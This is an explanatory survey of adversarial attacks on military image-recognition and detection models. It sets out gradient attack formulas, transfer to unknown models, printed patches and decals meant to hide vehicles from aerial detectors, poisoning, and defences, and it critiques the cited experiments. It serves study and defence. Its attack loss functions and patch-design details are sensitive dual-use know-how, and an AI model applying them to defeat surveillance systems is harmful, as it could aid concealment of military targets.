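# Adversarial attacks on military autonomous systems, image recognition and network security models

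## How a trained model can be attacked

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by manipulating the data it learns from or the input it receives. Unlike a conventional cyberattack, it can leave the computer and its software untouched. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

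Armed forces now use these models where a mistake can kill. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target in a January 2026 test. The aircraft maker Saab has let an AI agent fly a Gripen E fighter in air-combat trials, according to Singsit (2026) in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. In network defence, AI tools rank security alerts by severity and pass the list to a human analyst, as Bastian (2022) described for the US Army Cyber Institute in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*.

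### From pixels to a score

A model receives a digital image as a long list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three if the image is in colour). This section uses 0 for black and 1 for white. An image classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each of several categories and returns the category with the highest score. An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it.

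The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until these sums correctly classify a large set of labelled examples. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums with simple non-linear steps between them, but it responds to small changes in its input much as a linear model would, because designers choose components that behave this way to make the network easy to train.

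A linear model adds up its weighted inputs, so many small changes to an image can add up to a large change in the score. For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels, and the model's weights might all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.

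How much a score change of 2.0 matters depends on the model. If the model chooses between "tank" and "truck" on the usual logistic scale, a score of +1 corresponds to a 73% probability of "tank". An attack that lowers the score to −1 reduces that probability to 27%, so the model now classifies the picture as a truck, even though it looks the same to a person.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect here. Some pixels raise the score and others lower it, so the typical net shift is about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the designed pattern produces. A serious experiment therefore needs a control, which is the same test run with no attack or with a random pattern in place of the designed one. Without a control, researchers cannot tell whether the design caused the damage or any disturbance would have.

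Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) put the argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n pixels may move by ε and the average weight has size m, the score can shift by ε × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity. As evidence, they attacked a plain logistic classifier, which has no hidden layers, and its error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25, a large allowance that they defended because the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them easily.

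### The gradient attack

A deep network has no single list of weights from which an attacker could read off the harmful direction. The attacker gets it from the gradient instead. Training relies on a loss, written L, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for the correct label. To train the model, a developer adjusts the weights so that L falls. To attack the finished model, someone holds the weights still and adjusts the image so that L rises. The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the pixels, lists how quickly the loss would change with each one, and a standard routine called backpropagation computes it in one pass. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues then takes a single step:

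x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, x' is the altered one and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel changes by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model this is exactly the worked example above, and no other change within the limit raises the loss more. The method treats a deep network as linear near x, which is an approximation, but one network still misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

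The altered image is an adversarial example: an input changed on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong.

Because the approximation is only good nearby, many small steps beat one large one. The iterated attack divides the allowance into T portions of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each step:

x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L at x(t)) ]

Clipping moves any pixel that has left the permitted range around its original value back into that range. Projected gradient descent, the usual test of a defence, follows the same scheme. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared the single-step and repeated versions on 1,000 photographs, using a common network, ResNet-50, and allowing each pixel to change by up to 16/255. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended failure, was 49.2% with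 one step and 99.6% with ten. This rate does not measure how much the failure would matter to a mission.

An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for a chosen false label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Such targeted attacks are harder, and Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for them, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

### Patterns that survive a camera

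The attacks described so far require the attacker to edit an image's pixels directly. In the field, the attacker can only change the scene, and the effects of lighting, the lens and the sensor obscure a brightness change of two hundredths. Attackers therefore usually use an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers one area of the scene and makes a vision model fail. They don't try to make the patch subtle, so its pixels can take any value a printer can produce. They compute the pattern with the same gradient ascent, applied only to the patch's pixels. Vassilev and colleagues list printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Other researchers have designed patterns to hide vehicles and aircraft from overhead cameras.

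A patch designed on one photograph tends to fail as soon as the camera moves. To prevent that, the attacker averages over viewing conditions, a technique with the formal name expectation over transformation. Let p be the pattern and t a random viewing condition, such as an angle, a distance or a level of light. The attacker looks for the p that makes the average loss as large as possible:

maximise over p: average over t of L( model's output for the scene with p, viewed under t )

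The attacker samples a batch of conditions, simulates how the patch would look in each, computes a gradient for each and adjusts the patch along the average gradient. Details that help at only one angle cancel out, leaving a pattern that does some harm under all the sampled conditions. But the averaging covers only the conditions the attacker thought to simulate, so a patch prepared for clear daylight may not work in fog.

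Vassilev and colleagues note that object detectors are harder to fool in this way than classifiers, because the attack has to succeed in several candidate boxes of different sizes at once. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that the output of perception feeds directly into planning and control, often with little human oversight, so a vehicle that misreads an object can steer wrongly. They single out Tesla's driving software, which relies on cameras and omits radar and laser ranging, as the clearest example of the industry's move towards vision alone.

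### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

All the attacks described above happen after training. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, can control and knows. The three goals it lists are making a system useless to everyone (availability breakdown), making it produce particular wrong outputs (integrity violation) and extracting secrets from it (privacy compromise).

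An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model. It does not require mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the fraudsters had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images. Gradient attacks are therefore useful for measuring what a capable opponent could do to a model, but they are a poor guide to the methods most opponents use.

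A poisoning attack alters the data from which a model learns. The simplest form is to change labels, so that pictures of one thing are labeled as another. In a subtler form, which researchers tested on spam filters in 2008, the attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages. The attacker doesn't need to change any labels, because the messages really are spam. Routine accuracy checks reveal damage this broad. An attacker can also plant a trigger during training, which is a pattern that makes the model give wrong outputs whenever it appears. Routine checks miss this because the model performs normally when the pattern is absent.

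Attackers use model extraction and model inversion to steal information rather than to sabotage the model. In extraction, the attacker reconstructs the model, or enough of it to be useful, from its outputs. Inversion recovers features of the training data, which for an army could reveal what its recognition software has learned to look for. Bastian calls both "model inversion", while NIST keeps them apart. The distinction matters because extraction also helps an attacker prepare for evasion, since gradients can be computed on a good copy of the model.

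### What the attacker can reach

A gradient attack requires the model's weights, which a military opponent will rarely have. The attacker's level of access largely determines which attacks are possible. Bastian distinguishes three levels of access and gives examples of how an adversary might gain each.

White-box access means the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights and gradients. An adversary could gain this access by identifying the open-source components used in a military model or by breaking into the code base. All the formulas above then apply directly. Few attackers have this access, but evaluators still test under this assumption to see how the model performs against the best-informed opponent.

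With black-box access, the attacker can only query the model by submitting inputs and reading outputs. Bastian gives the example of a captured device that is hardened against tampering and still running its analysis software. The captor cannot read the weights but can show the device a series of pictures. If the device returns confidence scores, the captor can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the captor can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and gradually make it more like the desired image while keeping it misclassified. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A captured device may have no way to limit queries as a remote service can.

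In a hidden-box attack, the adversary has no access to the model. They observe how the other side conducts surveillance, guess what kind of model it uses, and base the attack on that guess. This is the most likely situation in war and the hardest for the attacker.

Publications use these terms differently. The NIST taxonomy has no separate "hidden box" category. Its "black box" covers both attackers who can query the model and those who have no knowledge of it at all, and it adds a "gray box" for attackers who know, say, the architecture but not the weights. A black-box result may therefore assume thousands of queries in one publication and none in another.

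### Transfer to a model out of reach

An attacker without access to the target model can build or obtain a stand-in model and use white-box methods to design an attack on it. That attack may also work on the target, an effect called transfer.

In 2022, Bastian presented a demonstration using face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A ResNet50 network represented the deployed system, and a DenseNet121, which has a different internal layout, was the attacker's stand-in. The evaluators trained the two on separate parts of VGG Face 2, a large collection of face photographs, so they shared no training images. They then used the fast gradient sign method to design attacks on the stand-in, fed the altered images to the ResNet50 and measured the results over 100,000 image pairs. Bastian reported a substantial impact on performance despite the differences between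 the models. He called this a black-box transfer attack, but by his own definitions it is a hidden-box attack, because the attacker had no information about the deployed model.

The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. Both halves of the training data came from one collection, so they had the same kinds of photographs and presumably the same biases, whereas an enemy's images of tanks may look nothing like one's own. The altered images also went straight into the matcher as files, without passing through a camera.

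Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction harmful to one is harmful to others. They tested this on handwritten digits by comparing a deep network with a simple linear classifier. When both got an altered digit wrong, the linear classifier picked the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A third, markedly non-linear model agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. On this evidence, linearity explains a good part of transfer, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't explain all of it.

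Newer work shows that how well an attack transfers to other networks depends heavily on the attack method. Wang and colleagues designed attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks, including VGG-16, which has a similar design, and a vision transformer, which is built on different principles.

| Attack designed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
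| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS, a recent method | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

The plain iterated attack succeeds almost every time on the stand-in model but transfers worst to other models, because it overfits to the quirks of the stand-in. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces this overfitting. OPS accumulates gradients over many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the image. This makes the attack less sensitive to differences between models, roughly as averaging over viewing conditions makes it less sensitive to differences between camera angles.

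These rates are for a generous limit of 16/255, which lets each pixel change by about 6% of the full brightness range. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this customary limit can overestimate how well attacks really transfer to other models. Under it, the choice of stand-in model alone can produce high success rates.

Reported success rates against closed commercial models vary widely. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, designed altered images using three openly available models that match pictures with text. When ten commercial models that handle both text and images were tested, they answered as if shown a different scene, chosen by the attacker, in 77.1% of cases on average. An older method using the same three open models succeeded in 36.2%. *JECA^2* (2026), a study of attacks on models that detect forged images,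 found success rates of only 11.9% to 18.2% on closed general-purpose models, compared with 2.7% for random noise. The tasks and attacks differ too much to compare these results directly, and no single success rate can be assumed to hold for another system. A claim about a military model would need a test on that model or a very similar one.

Attacks can also transfer between models when the input comes through a camera. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a physical patch designed with the face recogniser ArcFace and tested on ten people. In checks against one standard face database, ArcFace misidentified them in 63.4% of video frames indoors and 65.5% outdoors. FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, misidentified them in 92.0% of frames indoors and 96.0% outdoors. Transfer is unlikely to make a patch more effective, so the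 gap suggests that FaceNet is easier to fool than ArcFace.

### Adversarial training and its price

The best-established defence turns the attack into teaching material. In adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and includes them with their correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the standard formulation, a min-max problem:

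minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ, with no entry larger than ε, of L( model θ's output for x + δ, y ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the worst permitted change to each training image. In the outer part, the defender adjusts the weights so that even this change produces a small loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with the iterated attack. They run a few steps of the attack, update the weights once, and repeat this over the whole training set, which takes a lot of computation.

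In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same strength left it at 86% to 90%, as we would expect from the arithmetic in the worked example. When the adversarially trained model did err, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

On those simple digits, the training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images, but on harder tasks it usually lowers it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, collected published models for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 68 undefended models averaged 75.8% accuracy on ordinary images and the 17 defended ones 71.7%. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, the averages were 94.0% and 87.7%. These averages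 compare different models, not the same models before and after hardening, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost. The loss still matters to a military user, because a hardened model makes extra mistakes every day but is useful as a defence only during an attack.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of change covered by the inner maximisation. Training against tiny changes to every pixel, for example, does not prepare a model for a garish patch on a roof. Other defences have fared worse. Vassilev and colleagues describe how one group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks for each, and they recommend testing any new defence in the same way. They consider two other approaches promising. Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, though it too reduces accuracy. Formal verification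 proves mathematically that no small change can alter the answer, but it does not yet scale to large models.

Adversarial training also affects how often attacks transfer. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks against 181 models. With ordinary stand-ins, the attacks raised the average error of undefended ImageNet models from 24.2% to 57.4%, but that of defended models only from 28.3% to 30.0%. Adding a defended stand-in raised the error of defended models somewhat further, to as much as 32.7%, but made the attacks much less effective against undefended models. Awad and colleagues also found that defended stand-ins worked better against defended targets, cutting their accuracy to 13.2%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary stand-ins. In their tests, however, defended stand-ins also worked better against undefended targets. The results may differ because Awad and colleagues used a single attack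 method and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the limit Fenaux and colleagues applied to ImageNet.

If attackers gain by matching the defender's choice, the defender has some reason to keep that choice secret. Fenaux and colleagues modeled the contest as a game and found that secrecy was worth very little. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and benchmark, and never by more than about one percentage point.

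## Printed patterns that hide vehicles and aircraft from aerial cameras

Armed forces increasingly use object detectors to search camera footage for vehicles, because searching by eye is tedious and exhausting. An adversarial patch on a vehicle's roof or on the ground beside it is meant to make the detector miss the vehicle. Results so far depend heavily on whether the pattern is digital or printed. Patterns inserted directly into image files can hide almost every vehicle. Printed patterns photographed from a height sharply lowered a detector's confidence in one test but had no detectable effect in another.

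### How a detector decides that a vehicle is there

Several of the main studies attack YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018. It divides an image into three grids, from coarse to fine, and proposes three boxes for every grid cell. A 256-by-256-pixel image yields about 4,000 candidate boxes. For each box, the model outputs a position and size, a probability for each category, and an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object.

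Almost all of these boxes cover empty ground. The software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, often 0.5. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score. The operator sees only the boxes that are left. An attacker can therefore hide a car by pushing the objectness of every box on it below the threshold, without making the model classify the car as something else.

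Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, wrote this goal as a loss for the attacker to minimise:

L(P) = max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

P is the patch, and S is the set of objectness scores that the model gives to an image containing it. The attack lowers the highest score because one remaining detection box is enough to reveal a car. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine speckle. The attacker uses the gradient of L to adjust the patch, averaging over random sizes, rotations and brightness levels.

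### TNO's overlay on military vehicles

In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research institute TNO tested a digital attack on military vehicles, described in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used public videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, several armoured carriers, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drives in a circle 100 metres across, 1,000 to 5,000 metres from cameras that recorded visible light by day and mid-wave infrared by day and night. The team trained YOLOv3 on the footage taken from up to 4,500 metres away and assumed an attacker with white-box access.

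Their pattern was a faint overlay on the whole frame, not a printed patch. The same overlay went on every frame and changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The team computed it with the iterated gradient attack, aiming for an output with no detections. They measured the damage by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false detections. A detection counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

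In the main test, the team designed the overlay using two vehicles, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, and applied it to the other seven. In daytime infrared, the average mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02. The median reduction was 97%, and every vehicle's score fell by at least 93%. In a second test, they designed the overlay using footage from 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances, where the average fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength lowered the score by less than 1%, and a shuffled copy of the overlay lowered it by 16%, so most of the overlay's effect came from the arrangement of its pixels.

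The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% for the distance test too, but the median of the results at individual distances is 90%. Some of the reductions were also measured on a detector that was already failing. At 4,500 metres, its mAP was 0.10 before any attack, so the 100% reduction at that distance was a drop of only 0.10.

The overlay was much less effective on footage from a different sensor or time of day. The table shows the average reduction in mAP for each combination.

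| Overlay designed on | Tested on infrared, day | Tested on infrared, night | Tested on visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

So a system that combined several sensors would be harder to fool with one pattern. However, the team trained a separate detector for each kind of footage, so these losses reflect a change of model as well as sensor.

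To use such an overlay, an attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream, for instance during maintenance or through a tampered software update. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful white-box attack unlikely because military systems have layered security. An intruder with that much access could also freeze or replace the video, although an operator would be more likely to notice that. The TNO result is useful mainly as a measure of how badly this kind of detector can fail, and is weak evidence of what an enemy could do with paint or paper.

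### Printed patches on real cars

Du and colleagues had already tested paper patches. They trained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars and designed patches for a street seen from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and for a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. With the strips, the attacker doesn't have to alter the car, which can drive into the pattern.

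The researchers filmed three cars with and without the patches, then divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average without it. The table gives this ratio for the two cars filmed at both sites, when they were stationary and in sunlight.

| Car | Patch | Street, 40 m | Car park, 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Roof | 25% | 51% |
| White | Roof | 29% | 75% |
| Grey | Strips on the ground | 43% | not tested |
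| White | Strips on the ground | 75% | not tested |

Unpatched cars in the car park often scored above 0.9. If a car starting at 0.9 keeps 25% of its score, it ends at about 0.23 and disappears from the operator's screen. If it keeps 75%, it ends at about 0.68 and the detector still reports it. On these figures, the roof patch would usually hide a car from the tenth floor but not always from the drone. Height doesn't fully explain the difference, because a third car, blue and parked in the shade, kept only 21% of its score in the car park.

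The test favoured the attacker, who had white-box access and hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where the patches would be used. It also lacked a printed control. In simulation, random patterns on roofs in the car park lowered objectness by 51% on average, twice the reduction that the printed patch achieved on the white car there. The printed patch's effect could therefore have come merely from covering part of the roof. Covering is a less likely explanation for the street results, where random roof patterns lowered the simulated score by 29% and the printed designs lowered the real one by 66% to 80%.

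In simulation, the strips lowered objectness by 81% and the roof patch by 71%, but the roof patch did better when the designs were printed and tested on the street. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small placement error or change of viewpoint alters their position relative to the car.

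Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of the experiment and added mAP as a measure. Their results for printed patterns are Du and colleagues' earlier measurements, which they credit, so the two papers contain only one physical experiment. The new digital results for the street were as follows.

| Pattern | mAP | Average reduction in objectness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | – |
| Random, on the roof | 20.0% | 29% |
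| Designed, on the roof | 6.0% | 73% |
| Random, strips on the ground | 27.3% | 21% |
| Designed, strips on the ground | 7.5% | 86% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the designed patterns, rather than the mere presence of a patch, caused most of the damage. Their objectness figures support this, but their mAP figures do not. A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points and the designed one lowered it by 50, so covering the roof accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop.

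They also varied the weight on smoothness in the attacker's loss and found that some smoothing helped the attack even before anyone printed the pattern. With no smoothness term, the strips lowered objectness by only 33%. The reduction rose to 81% at a weight of 1, then fell to 47% at a weight of 40, which left the strips an almost uniform colour.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tested printed patches in a desert against models trained on aerial and satellite pictures. According to a later summary in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), the study found the attack substantially harder to carry out than under the conditions of earlier work. It concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work had suggested.

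### Size and angle

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) studied how the camera's position affects how well a patch works. They digitally pasted patches into photographs to attack ResNet-50, an image classifier whose weights they knew. They used targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. The results therefore show how geometry affects patches in general, but the exact limits may differ for a detector that looks for tanks.

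In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) designed patches for 100 target categories and varied their size, rotation and position. Size mattered most, and position made little difference. Success dropped strongly once the patch was narrower than 30% of the image's edge. Shrinking a patch designed at a large size also reduced its success less than enlarging one designed at a small size, probably because a large pattern relies less on individual pixels.

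The 30% figure does not apply directly to aerial footage, since a detector classifies each vehicle from the region around it, not from the whole frame. But the underlying problem is worse from the air, because the attacker can't choose how high the drone flies. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work showing a related problem for aircraft on the ground, where a patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft is too small to affect the detection of a large one.

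Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, turned the patch away from the camera, as when a drone photographs a roof from the side. The attack's success dropped steeply at about 60 degrees and reached zero by 70 degrees in almost every case. Foreshortening is the likely cause, since a flat sheet looks half as wide when turned by 60 degrees and about a third as wide at 70 degrees.

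An attacker can prepare for such angles by including them when designing the patch. Fendley and colleagues tested this with rotation within the image plane, like turning a picture on a wall. Patches designed for a wide range of rotations had a lower peak success than specialised ones but a higher average. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues called this a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none" pathology in *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (2021).

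Lennon and colleagues found that designing over a wider range of angles usually raised success. For the five target categories that were easiest to attack, designing over the full circle raised average success across all rotations from 8% to 81%. For turns away from the camera, designing over 60 degrees to either side raised it from 34% to 52%. There were small exceptions, such as the five hardest categories, where extending the range from 40 to 60 degrees lowered the average from 9% to 7%. None of the designs moved the cutoff much beyond 60 degrees.

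### Decals in a printer's own colours

A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Earlier work usually dealt with this by penalising colours far from a standard list, as Du and colleagues did. Shrestha and colleagues instead tested their printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the ones requested.

They then designed two decals, each two metres square, with identical settings except for the palette. One could use an idealised set of colours, and the other only colours the printer had produced. They tested the decals in a computer-rendered city, using 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups that had not been used in the design. The simulated camera was 19 to 63 metres up, looking straight down or at angles of up to 70 degrees from vertical.

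The researchers tested the decals on four object detectors and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. They designed the decals with white-box access to one detector and one segmentation model. For every model, they also tested a plain decal of the same size and subtracted its success rate from the attack's.

The attack barely worked against the detectors. The designed decals hid 3% to 7% of the vehicles that a detector had found in the unaltered image, but the plain decal hid 1% to 5%. The design added at most 2.6 percentage points, and only about 2 points against the detector whose weights the attacker knew.

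The segmentation models were more vulnerable, but to very different degrees. With the printer's colours, the design added 60 percentage points against DeepLabv3 but less than 2 against SegFormer-B2.

### What printing and distance cost the attacker

Averaged over three repeated designs, the limited ink palette raised the attack's success rate against DeepLabv3 from 66% to 78%, but lowered it from 55% to 43% against CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its category from a text prompt. Against the detectors, it either made no difference or slightly weakened the attack.

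Shrestha and colleagues suspected that duller colours had led the optimiser to produce coarser patterns, which survive better at a distance. They designed eleven more decals to test this, but neither the vividness of the colours nor their number explained the result. Three palettes with the same number of colours and similar vividness, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The hues available to the printer evidently affect the success rate, but nobody yet knows why.

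Stricter printability requirements reduce the attack's success more. When the researchers required a smaller decal, 1.2 metres square, to avoid fine detail, keep to a limited palette and resemble a plausible cargo marking, its success rate against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

**Distance and blur.** A camera averages everything that falls within one pixel. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide, even if its design has 256 dots from edge to edge. Detail smaller than a pixel is lost before the image reaches the model. With the camera looking almost straight down, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 69% at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and under 4% above 50 metres. These tests did not include motion blur because the simulated camera stood still for each picture.

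The attack's success rate against the same model was 29% at viewing angles within 10 degrees of vertical, 4% between 40 and 50 degrees, and zero beyond 60. This agrees well with APL's cutoff, although the two teams attacked different kinds of model.

Ordinary changes in light mattered less. In the rendered city, the rate ranged from 11% in the evening to 17% in the morning. On the real street, the printed roof patches worked about as well in shade as in sun on the grey car, and somewhat better in shade on the white one.

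Du and colleagues found that simulating rain, fog and snow while designing the patch weakened its effect on objectness, even when they tested it in simulated bad weather. Woo and Lee also found a weaker effect on objectness, but their weather-trained patches lowered mAP slightly more than the others did. Whether simulating weather helps therefore depends on the measure, and neither paper includes footage of a printed patch in real rain or fog.

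An attacker has to print the decal before knowing where the camera will be. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this limits the attack by fitting a separate printable decal to each of 24 views from almost directly overhead. All 24 succeeded against SegFormer-B0, but a single printable decal designed to work across many vehicles and views succeeded in only 10 of the 24. Fooling the model in every view required decals fitted to the exact image, which an attacker on the ground cannot foresee.

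**An unknown detector.** The studies by TNO and by Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches designed on YOLOv2 transferred poorly to its successor, YOLOv3, and to Faster R-CNN, which works on different principles. In the rendered city, transfer was erratic. The attack degraded DeepLabv3, which the attacker had not used, far more than SegFormer-B0, which the attacker knew completely. However, DeepLabv3 also lost 17% of its vehicles to the plain decal, so it may be a fragile model.

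*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested patches designed on three older image classifiers against five object detectors, using everyday photographs. The patches lowered mean average precision (mAP) by only three to four points, for instance from 36.7 to 33.4 for YOLOv8. Adding random noise to the patched images lowered YOLOv8's mAP to 15.9, but the comparison did not include noise without a patch, so it can't show how much the patch contributed.

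### A printed test on model vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model photographed from close up looks as large in the picture as a real vehicle photographed from a height, so they could reproduce the scale of the simulated views indoors and on a driveway. They took 24 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the equivalent height was within the simulated range, and the detector found the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal.

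The attack failed in all 21 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, the upper limit the researchers give. At that rate, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − 0.133)²¹, or about 5%. The researchers had expected a rate of 12.1% from simulation, which is below the limit, so the test was too small to show that printing weakened the attack.

Even this limit may be too low, since the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together. If each position counts once, the same formula gives an upper limit of 35%. The session's one success came from a photograph whose equivalent height was below the simulated range, which fits the finding that patches work better up close.

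An earlier test by Du and colleagues got much stronger effects from real cars, but it differs from the test by Shrestha and colleagues in too many ways for a direct comparison. Du's team attacked a different detector with a patch tailored to the site and measured how far the detector's score fell. Shrestha's team used a decal meant for many vehicles and counted a success only when the detector no longer detected the vehicle. Neither team tested a military vehicle, and both stayed within about 60 metres, far below the heights at which larger surveillance drones and satellites operate.

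### Defences that look for the patch

A patch has to be large and conspicuous to work, so a defender can look for it. Kumar and Agarwal built a collection of 4,000 clean photographs and 40,000 that each contained one of ten patches. They used an existing neural network to turn each photograph into a list of features, then trained a simple classifier to detect whether a patch was present.

When the test photographs contained the patch used to train the classifier, the best combination was right about 99% of the time. With patches that were not in its training data, the best average accuracy was 80% on one set of photographs and 77% on the other, and image noise lowered accuracy by another five or six points. The combination that did best on familiar patches was among those whose accuracy dropped most on new ones. An enemy would presumably use a new patch, so the lower figures are the relevant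 ones. If the error rate were the same for clean and patched images, 80% accuracy would mean a false alarm on one in five clean frames, far too many for continuous video.

Kumar and Agarwal did not test an attacker who knew about the classifier. Such an attacker can include this defence in the gradient calculation and search for a pattern that both hides the vehicle and evades the classifier. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested attackers of this kind in a comparison of 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors. Attackers who adapted could substantially bypass existing defences. Defences held up relatively well if they used complex or randomised models or relied on properties that all patches share.

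The same comparison found that accuracy in locating patches is a poor guide to how well a defence works. After locating a patch, the software must still remove or mask it and recognise the vehicle underneath. The detector's average precision on attacked objects is a better guide. Training on the study's 94 varied patches improved existing defences by about 15% on that measure.

None of the aerial experiments by Du, Woo, Shrestha or their colleagues included a defence. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that defences that find patches by their abrupt changes in brightness would have difficulty detecting printable decals, which have fewer of these changes. They also warn that a defence test needs a plain decal as a control, or the defence will get credit for undoing damage that the design never caused.

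Woo and Lee suggest comparing consecutive video frames, since a patch may hide a car in some frames but not others. For overlays like TNO's, van Lier and colleagues propose looking for unusually fine texture, which a camera's optics would normally blur and which makes compressed files larger. Both checks are still proposals, and an attacker who expected them could try to design around them.

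## Hidden triggers planted in training data

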